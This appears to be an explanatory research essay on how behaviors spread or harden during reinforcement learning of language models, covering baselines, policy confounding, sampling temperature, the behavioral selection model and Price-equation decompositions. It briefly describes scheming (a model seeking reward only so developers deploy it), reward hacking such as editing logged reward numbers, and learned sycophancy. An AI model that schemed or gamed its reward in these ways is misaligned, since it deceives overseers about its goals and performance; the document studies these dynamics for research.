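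Later work was more encouraging. Chung and colleagues had already found that even the natural gradient converges to the best action with a suitable baseline. Suau credits a 2022 paper by Mei and others with proving that the expected reward is such a baseline. The proofs from 2024 and 2025 covered the ordinary policy gradient with noisy rewards and a constant learning rate.

These results are relevant to GRPO because its baseline estimates the expected reward. If all 16 attempts show the habit and earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the update doesn't strengthen the habit, whereas the natural gradient without a baseline would strengthen it once for each attempt. The baseline therefore removes the runaway feedback in the example, but clipping still favors common tokens.

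### Reinforcement without a limit

An agent that settles on a useful behavior can also become far more certain of it than its small advantage seems to justify. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn give the example of a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The model at first chooses each word half the time. Its baseline starts at zero and after that is the last reward it received.

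The model's first "wedding" has an advantage of 1 and raises the word's probability to 73 percent. The baseline is now 1, so the next "party" has an advantage of −0.5, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82 percent. The baseline then falls to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5, and its probability rises to 88 percent. Each switch between the words adds to the logit of "wedding", which grows without limit even though the model learns nothing new about either reward.

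A commenter objected that the baseline's fluctuations are a side issue caused by its learning rate. The commenter thought the real problem was insufficient exploration, and that an agent that knows which action is best should almost always take it. The bandit proofs support the point about the baseline, since the best action's probability goes to 1 under the ordinary policy gradient even without fluctuations. Turner replied that reward should shape how a model makes decisions, and that a finite amount of reinforcement should be enough to do this.

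The argument doesn't explain how a neutral habit could harden. If both words earned 0.5, the first choice would raise its own logit by 0.5, and every advantage after that would be zero, so the early preference would persist without growing. The argument applies better to behavior that was useful when the model learned it. By the time the behavior stops helping, its logit may be so high that the model rarely tries the alternative.

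As a remedy, Turner proposes subtracting the reward the model expects from the action it took, instead of the reward it expects overall. In the example, the logit for "wedding" then rises by 1 in total and the logit for "party" by 0.5, and the updates stop with "wedding" at a probability of about 62 percent. In general, each update is proportional to the change it causes in the expected reward for the action, so the updates add up to a fixed amount.

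A neutral habit would then return to its original rate once the model had tried both options, because each would have gained the same amount. Accidental reinforcement would therefore wash out even without a KL penalty. But a slightly harmful habit would also end up close to its original rate, because a 0.01 difference in reward would change its logit by only about 0.01.

Einhorn tried the method on a very small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. With ordinary PPO, the model immediately learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. With the new method, the model kept mixing its choices, but results varied between runs and it tended to drift toward choosing at random. Turner says in a later footnote that evidence has made him less inclined to blame training on human feedback for the lack of variety in language models, though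 he still considers the theoretical argument correct under its assumptions.

### Habits that the agent comes to rely on

A narrow range of experience can also change what an agent pays attention to, so that a habit it could once have dropped becomes hard to do without. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the cause policy confounding, meaning that the agent's own behavior creates a correlation that the agent then learns to depend on.

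In one test, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step. Several routes are equally short, so at first it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. But if it always goes along the top after a green signal and along the bottom after a purple one, its location shows which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the color.

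To test whether agents had forgotten, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slide from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO then often went to the wrong goal. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training and fell once the agents settled on fixed routes, while scores on the ordinary maze stayed high.

The routes had become a habit. If an agent now strays onto the other route in training, it is likely to lose a point instead of gaining one, and the update makes straying less likely. The same thing could happen if a language model learned to solve problems only after writing a certain phrase. An evaluation that never interrupts the habit would not reveal the dependence.

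More varied experience helped. Suau and colleagues also trained DQN agents, which estimate the value of each action and learn from stored past experience. Agents that stored their last 100,000 experiences could still cope with the ice long after they had settled on the best policy. Those that stored only 10,000 did worse, because recent and nearly identical episodes had replaced the varied early ones. Making the agents act at random 10 percent of the time fixed this. Replacing 20 percent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze, but similar noise was not enough in another environment.

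In *Breaking Habits*, Suau found that the choice of baseline matters too. In one test, an agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training, it nearly always has the key when it reaches the door, so it could learn to move toward the door without checking whether it has the key. Even an agent moving at random has the key 83 percent of the time it is next to the door.

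If the agent learns from raw rewards, moving to the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. A reward of 0 produces no update, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. If it learns from advantages, success with the key counts for 0.305 and failure without it for −0.695. As the agent improves, the advantage for the common successes shrinks to 0.006, while the advantage for the rare failures reaches −0.994, so each failure has more influence on what the agent learns.

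Suau tested this with REINFORCE and PPO in three small grid environments, with ten runs per setting. Agents that learned from advantages did well even when the tests forced them off their usual paths, while those that learned from raw rewards did poorly. Dividing the advantages in each batch by their spread, as most versions of PPO do, removed the benefit because it made the tiny advantages of routine successes large again. Larger batches helped in two environments but had little effect in the maze with colored signals.

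GRPO also divides advantages by their spread, so it may have the same weakness, but the experiments didn't test GRPO or any language model. Giving rare failures more weight helps only while they still occur, and an agent that never arrives without the key has no such failures to learn from.

### Randomness from sampling and from updates

Developers can make a language model try more alternatives by raising its sampling temperature, a number that divides every logit before the model chooses. At a temperature of 1, a habit that appears in 99 percent of attempts has a logit of 4.6. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers that logit to 3.1, so the model omits the habit in 4.5 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that all of them show the habit drops from 85 to 48 percent. If the baseline is the average reward of those attempts and nothing corrects for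 the changed temperature, training discourages a harmful habit about four times as strongly.

A lower temperature has the opposite effect. At 0.6, the model would skip the habit in only about one attempt in 2,000. But a high temperature makes every rare token more likely, including those that are rare because they are mistakes.

Sampling settings can also make a habit look more fixed than it is. *DAPO* tests its models with top-p set to 0.7, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70 percent. If a habit depends on one token with a probability of 71 percent, it would appear in every test answer, even though the model would produce the alternative in 29 percent of attempts during training.

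Some agents explore without deliberate randomness. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and taking the one with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of situations. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

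Most of this churn did not improve the policy. Late in training, when performance had leveled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of situations. But the churn kept the agents trying different things, and in many games they learned well without added random actions. When the researchers removed both the random actions and most of the churn, performance often collapsed.

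A neutral habit should be hard to maintain in such an agent, because performing the habit and skipping it have equal value, and a small error in either estimate can reverse the choice. Churn fell substantially when the researchers used a method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the next best, which supports this explanation. But most switches were not between equivalent actions, so exact ties were not the main source of churn.

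This protection doesn't apply to language models that sample from their probabilities. Moving a habit's logit from 0.1 to −0.1 would reverse the choice of an agent that always takes the top option, but it would lower the rate of a sampled habit only from 52.5 to 47.5 percent. The same change would lower a 99 percent rate to 98.8 percent.

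## How to tell selection from chance in a training run

A habit can become more common during training because it raised the reward, because it occurred alongside something else that did, or by chance. The transcripts may look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A habit that raises the reward will probably return after developers remove it, unless they also change the reward. If a habit spread by chance, repeating the run might be enough to avoid it.

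### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab trash whenever trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that led to it. Patterns therefore gain influence to the extent that they cause behavior that gets them reinforced.

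Predicting whether a pattern will spread means working out which actions it would lead the agent to take and how those actions would affect reward. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a score from a separate grading model. Suppose a pattern makes the agent try to raise the reward number stored in the log files. Editing the log would not spread the pattern, because training doesn't use the logged number. But if the agent's best way to raise that number is to pass more tests, the real reward rises too and the pattern spreads. Their model therefore covers patterns that aim at something correlated with reward as well as those that aim at reward itself.

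Agents with very different motivations can all earn the highest possible reward. One might want reward for its own sake. Another might have an unrelated long-term goal and seek reward only so that developers will deploy it, which is known as scheming. A third might have a collection of narrow drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader. All three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

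When patterns do equally well, Mallen and Shlegeris expect the outcome to depend on "implicit priors", their catch-all term for influences other than selection. These include what the model learned from its original training text and any tendency of training to favor patterns that are simple or quick to compute. The number of possible patterns of a given kind also matters. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which is one argument for expecting it.

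They also suggest that tendencies an agent never exercises in training might fade. The policy gradient alone gives little reason to expect this, since it doesn't push on a tendency that never affects the agent's actions. Such a tendency would fade only if updates for other behavior disturbed it, or if something else in the training method worked against it.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes a prior probability. For a neutral habit, reward provides no evidence, so the prediction stays at the prior. If a model repeats "okay" in 20 percent of episodes before training, it should still do so in 20 percent afterward. Under REINFORCE with small steps, the rate stays the same on average but may differ in a single run.

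*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model based on these ideas to study when training favors reasoning about reward over behavior that earns high reward without it. In the model, more varied training favors reasoning about reward, even if that reasoning is rare at first. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs. On a logarithmic plot of initial rarity against variety, a roughly straight line separates the cases where the reasoning succeeds from those where it fails.

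Mallen and Shlegeris similarly argue that general patterns should spread because they can be reinforced in every training environment, while a narrow trick can be reinforced only in its own. A neutral habit gets no such advantage from being general, because an average update of zero in each of 100 environments still adds up to zero.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real AI models to reach the highest possible reward. Many current AI models probably finish training without using some reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. An agent might also learn early that training penalizes a crude hack, and so never try a subtler one that would get more reward. If training is strongly path-dependent in this way, Mallen and Shlegeris write, their model "isn't going to be very helpful" for predicting motivations. Their model also assumes an idealized policy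 gradient and leaves out quirks of the algorithms.

These limits matter for accidental habits because the basic model does not include luck, a lack of exploration or the side effects of clipping, which are the main reasons to expect such habits to harden.

### Splitting a trait's change into terms

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that discussion of why traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would provide common ground for testing them. They report verifying the framework on a range of models and reinforcement learning pipelines. If developers knew which pressure was spreading a harmful trait, they could address that pressure instead of suppressing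 the trait.

Soubki and colleagues had published a decomposition with a similar aim a month earlier, based on the Price equation. The full equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

As before, s is a response's score for the trait, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies the response's probability. For the repeated "okay", s is 1 if the response repeats the word and 0 otherwise, so the average score, T, is the fraction of responses that repeat it.

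Soubki and colleagues call the covariance the selection term, which measures how far the update moved probability toward responses with the trait. The other term, transmission, measures changes in the score of the same response. A response that repeats "okay" gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δs is zero and the transmission term disappears. Transmission matters for traits inside the model, such as the activity of an internal feature, because an update can change how the model represents the same text.

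The arithmetic example shows what the selection term measures. The model repeats "okay" in 20 percent of episodes, solves half its problems and learns from one episode with α = 1.

| Episode | Chance of occurring | ω with the word | ω without the word | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word repeated, answer right | 10% | 1.36 | 0.91 | +0.072 |
| Word repeated, answer wrong | 10% | 0.72 | 1.07 | −0.056 |
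| No repeat, answer right | 40% | 0.92 | 1.02 | −0.016 |
| No repeat, answer wrong | 40% | 1.08 | 0.98 | +0.016 |

In the first row, responses with the word become 1.36 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.36 − 0.2, or about 0.072, which matches the rise in the habit's rate from 20 to 27 percent. Under the equation, the whole change is therefore due to selection, even though the word did not contribute to the reward.

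Neither term isolates random drift. The selection term covers every shift of probability between responses, whatever caused it. Because the learning rate is so large, the four covariances in the table average about 0.002 instead of the zero expected for a neutral habit.

### How well the equation fits

A language model can write too many responses to list, so Soubki and colleagues estimate the covariance from a sample. They collect responses from the model before an update, score each one for the trait, and compute its probability under the updated model, which gives ω. To check the result, they sample new responses from both versions and measure the trait directly.

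Reusing the same responses can make small changes much easier to detect. If a habit appears in about 20 percent of responses, directly comparing 1,000 responses from each version gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The covariance estimate, which reuses one set of responses, has a standard error of about 0.06 points if ω typically varies by 5 percent between responses for reasons unrelated to the habit.

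Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. They varied how often the suggestion was right and ran each condition for 100 updates with three seeds. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when it was suggested with how often the model chose it when a different wrong answer was suggested.

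Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. In the experiment on internal features, estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The researchers trained only the layers above those features, which kept the transmission term at zero.

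This close fit confirms that the sampling works, but it doesn't explain why a trait spread. The equation is an identity, so with exact probabilities it would hold for any trait in any run. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting mechanism and say it can't forecast later training without further assumptions.

It also doesn't show whether a trait caused the reward. With four possible answers, a model that guesses is right 25 percent of the time. If hints are right half the time, a model that follows them is right 50 percent of the time. Following hints could therefore earn reward during training, even though hints weren't part of the reward.

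Soubki and colleagues ruled out that possibility in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Each response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that didn't affect reward but could be correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, without clipping or a KL penalty, the trait spread when it was correlated with high quality and declined when it was correlated with low quality. The covariance again tracked the trait closely. A positive covariance can therefore occur when a trait earns reward, when it accompanies reward without causing it, or by chance.

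### Separating a steady push from noise

One could separate drift from a consistent push by computing many updates from the same saved model, each with a fresh batch of episodes. The average covariance would measure the consistent push, and the variation between batches would measure the noise that causes drift.

Telling selection from chance takes a lot of data when selection is weak. With α = 1 and 64 episodes per batch, noise changes the rate of a 20 percent habit by about 0.4 percentage points per update. If the habit lowers accuracy by one point, selection lowers its rate by an average of only about 0.026 points per update. The average change would be two standard errors from zero after nearly 1,000 batches, or 62,500 episodes, which is as many as training takes. If the habit lowers accuracy by five points, about 40 batches would be enough.

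A weaker version of this test takes less compute because it uses the successive updates of a single run. Suppose that over 100 updates the covariance averages 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The total change is 2.5 times what noise alone would typically produce. That would be fairly good evidence of selection if someone had chosen the habit before looking at the run. But if someone tracked 1,000 unrelated neutral habits, about six would rise that far by chance, and people would be likely to notice those six.

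### What simpler tests can show

Developers can also repeat the run, compare the rewards of attempts with and without the habit, or remove the habit and measure performance. The table gives the ideal results for a habit that has become more common.

| Reason the habit spread | New seeds | Rewards on the same problem | Removing the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raised the reward | Grows in most runs | Higher with the habit | Performance falls |
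| It accompanied something that raised the reward | Grows in most runs | Higher with the habit | Little change |
| Random drift | Grows in some runs and shrinks in others | No difference | Little change |
| Clipping favored it | Grows in most runs if already common | No difference | Little change |

Each row has a different combination of results, so the tests together could in principle identify the cause, but each test can give misleading results.

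### Repeating the run with new seeds

Repeating the run with new seeds is the most direct test of chance. New seeds change the model's random choices and often the order of the problems, and drift wouldn't consistently favor the same habit. The original run shouldn't count toward the result, since people noticed the habit because it grew in that run. If a neutral habit is equally likely to rise or fall, it will rise in all of five new runs one time in 32. Among 1,000 such habits, about 31 would pass that test, so a broad search needs more runs. With ten new runs, only about one of the 1,000 would rise every time.

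Counting how many runs a habit rises or falls in can mislead when the habit starts out rare. Under linear reward-inaction, a neutral habit that starts at 10 percent disappears in nine runs out of ten, so someone who looked only at those counts might conclude that it was harmful. The average final rate is more informative, but estimating it takes many runs.

Different outcomes across runs also don't prove that the habit was neutral. Zhong's 60 self-rating runs diverged because the ratings changed along with the model. Runs with a fixed reward could diverge too, if a habit becomes useful only with practice.

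Agreement between runs also doesn't show that reward caused the habit. The runs usually all start from the same pretrained model, so they can share a habit from the start, and clipping can then make it more common in each one. Measuring the habit before training would show whether it was already there. Repeating the runs with random rewards would help identify the effect of clipping, because random rewards don't favor the habit and so could not explain why it still grew consistently.

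Complete runs are expensive, so developers might start several short runs from a saved version of the model. This could also show when a habit hardened. If runs from step 200 end up with very different rates of "okay", but runs from step 400 all stay near 99 percent, the habit probably hardened between those steps. Short runs can't show whether the habit would eventually disappear.

### Comparing rewards with and without the habit

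Comparing rewards takes less compute because it can use attempts that training has already produced. The comparison should be between attempts at the same problem, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the result, and GRPO already generates several attempts per problem. OpenAI used such a comparison to trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to the reward for its Nerdy personality.

Even on the same problem, attempts with a habit can earn more reward than attempts without it when the habit itself doesn't help. Suppose the model first decides whether to write code, which it does half the time. It is right in 70 percent of attempts with code and 30 percent of those without. It then repeats "okay" in 60 percent of attempts with code and 10 percent of the others, and the word doesn't affect the answer. Attempts with the word are still right 64 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent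 for the rest, because most of them also use code.

Training will make code more common because code raises the reward. If the model comes to write code in every attempt, the overall rate of "okay" will rise from 35 to 60 percent, even though the model's tendency to say "okay" once it has started writing code hasn't changed.

Researchers could find the effect of the word itself by stopping the model just before it might say "okay". They would have it continue from there many times with the word and many times without it, then compare the rewards. In this example, the difference in reward would disappear. If the word came first and made the model more likely to write code, the difference would remain, because the word would be helping to produce right answers.

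It is safer to repeat the comparison on versions of the model saved throughout training, because a phrase can stop helping, as Biddulph suggested for the loan model's remarks about nationality. A comparison made only at the end would then find no difference, even though reward had spread the phrase. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that different reasoning patterns had fairly stable success rates during training, while the model's use of each pattern changed. If a habit behaves like this, a comparison at one point in training should be a fair guide to the rest.

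Because a model shares parameters across situations, a habit can spread to situations where it was never rewarded. If OpenAI had compared only responses without the Nerdy prompt, it could have missed the reward that made goblins common. The comparison needs to include every kind of problem the model trained on.

### Removing the habit

Removing a habit tests whether the model uses it now, but gives only indirect evidence about how the habit spread. Even the test of current use can be hard to interpret, as the deletion tests on strange chains of thought showed.

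*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) has two versions of a search agent, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, share each attempt instead of simply deleting text. They split four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries and giving the final answer. Testing all 16 ways of assigning the roles shows how much of the improvement depends on each role.

The method gives each role a Shapley value, the average amount that role adds across every order in which the trained model could take over the roles. Suppose there were only two roles, reasoning and search decisions, and accuracy were 30 percent when the original model controlled both. Accuracy rises to 34 percent if the trained model takes over reasoning, 32 percent if it takes over search decisions, and 50 percent if it takes over both. Reasoning adds 4 points if it changes first and 18 if it changes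 last, so its Shapley value is 11 points. The value for search decisions is 9. Most of the gain appears only when the trained model controls both roles, and a test that removed one role at a time would count that part twice.

Selvendran studied Qwen and Llama agents that had improved by up to 32 percentage points. Query writing never accounted for more than 15 percent of the gain. In some smaller models, much of the gain came from the combination of reasoning and search decisions. The same approach could test an individual habit by letting the original model write only the passages where the habit appears. If performance stayed the same, the trained model's new way of writing those passages would probably be unnecessary for its performance.

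When a habit has no clear passage to replace, researchers can look inside the model instead. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares models that started from the same base and trained on the same data, some with reinforcement learning and some with supervised fine-tuning. Using problems that only the reinforcement-trained model solved, it identifies a small set of internal features that help across different tasks. Disabling these features affected performance, which should not happen if they merely accompanied good answers.

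An internal test should measure changes in behavior separately from changes in reward. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that one could define a pattern's influence as how much disabling the pattern changes the model's action probabilities. By that definition, a circuit that makes the model repeat "okay" in 99 percent of its answers has a large influence on that choice. Disabling it could nearly eliminate the repetition without changing accuracy.
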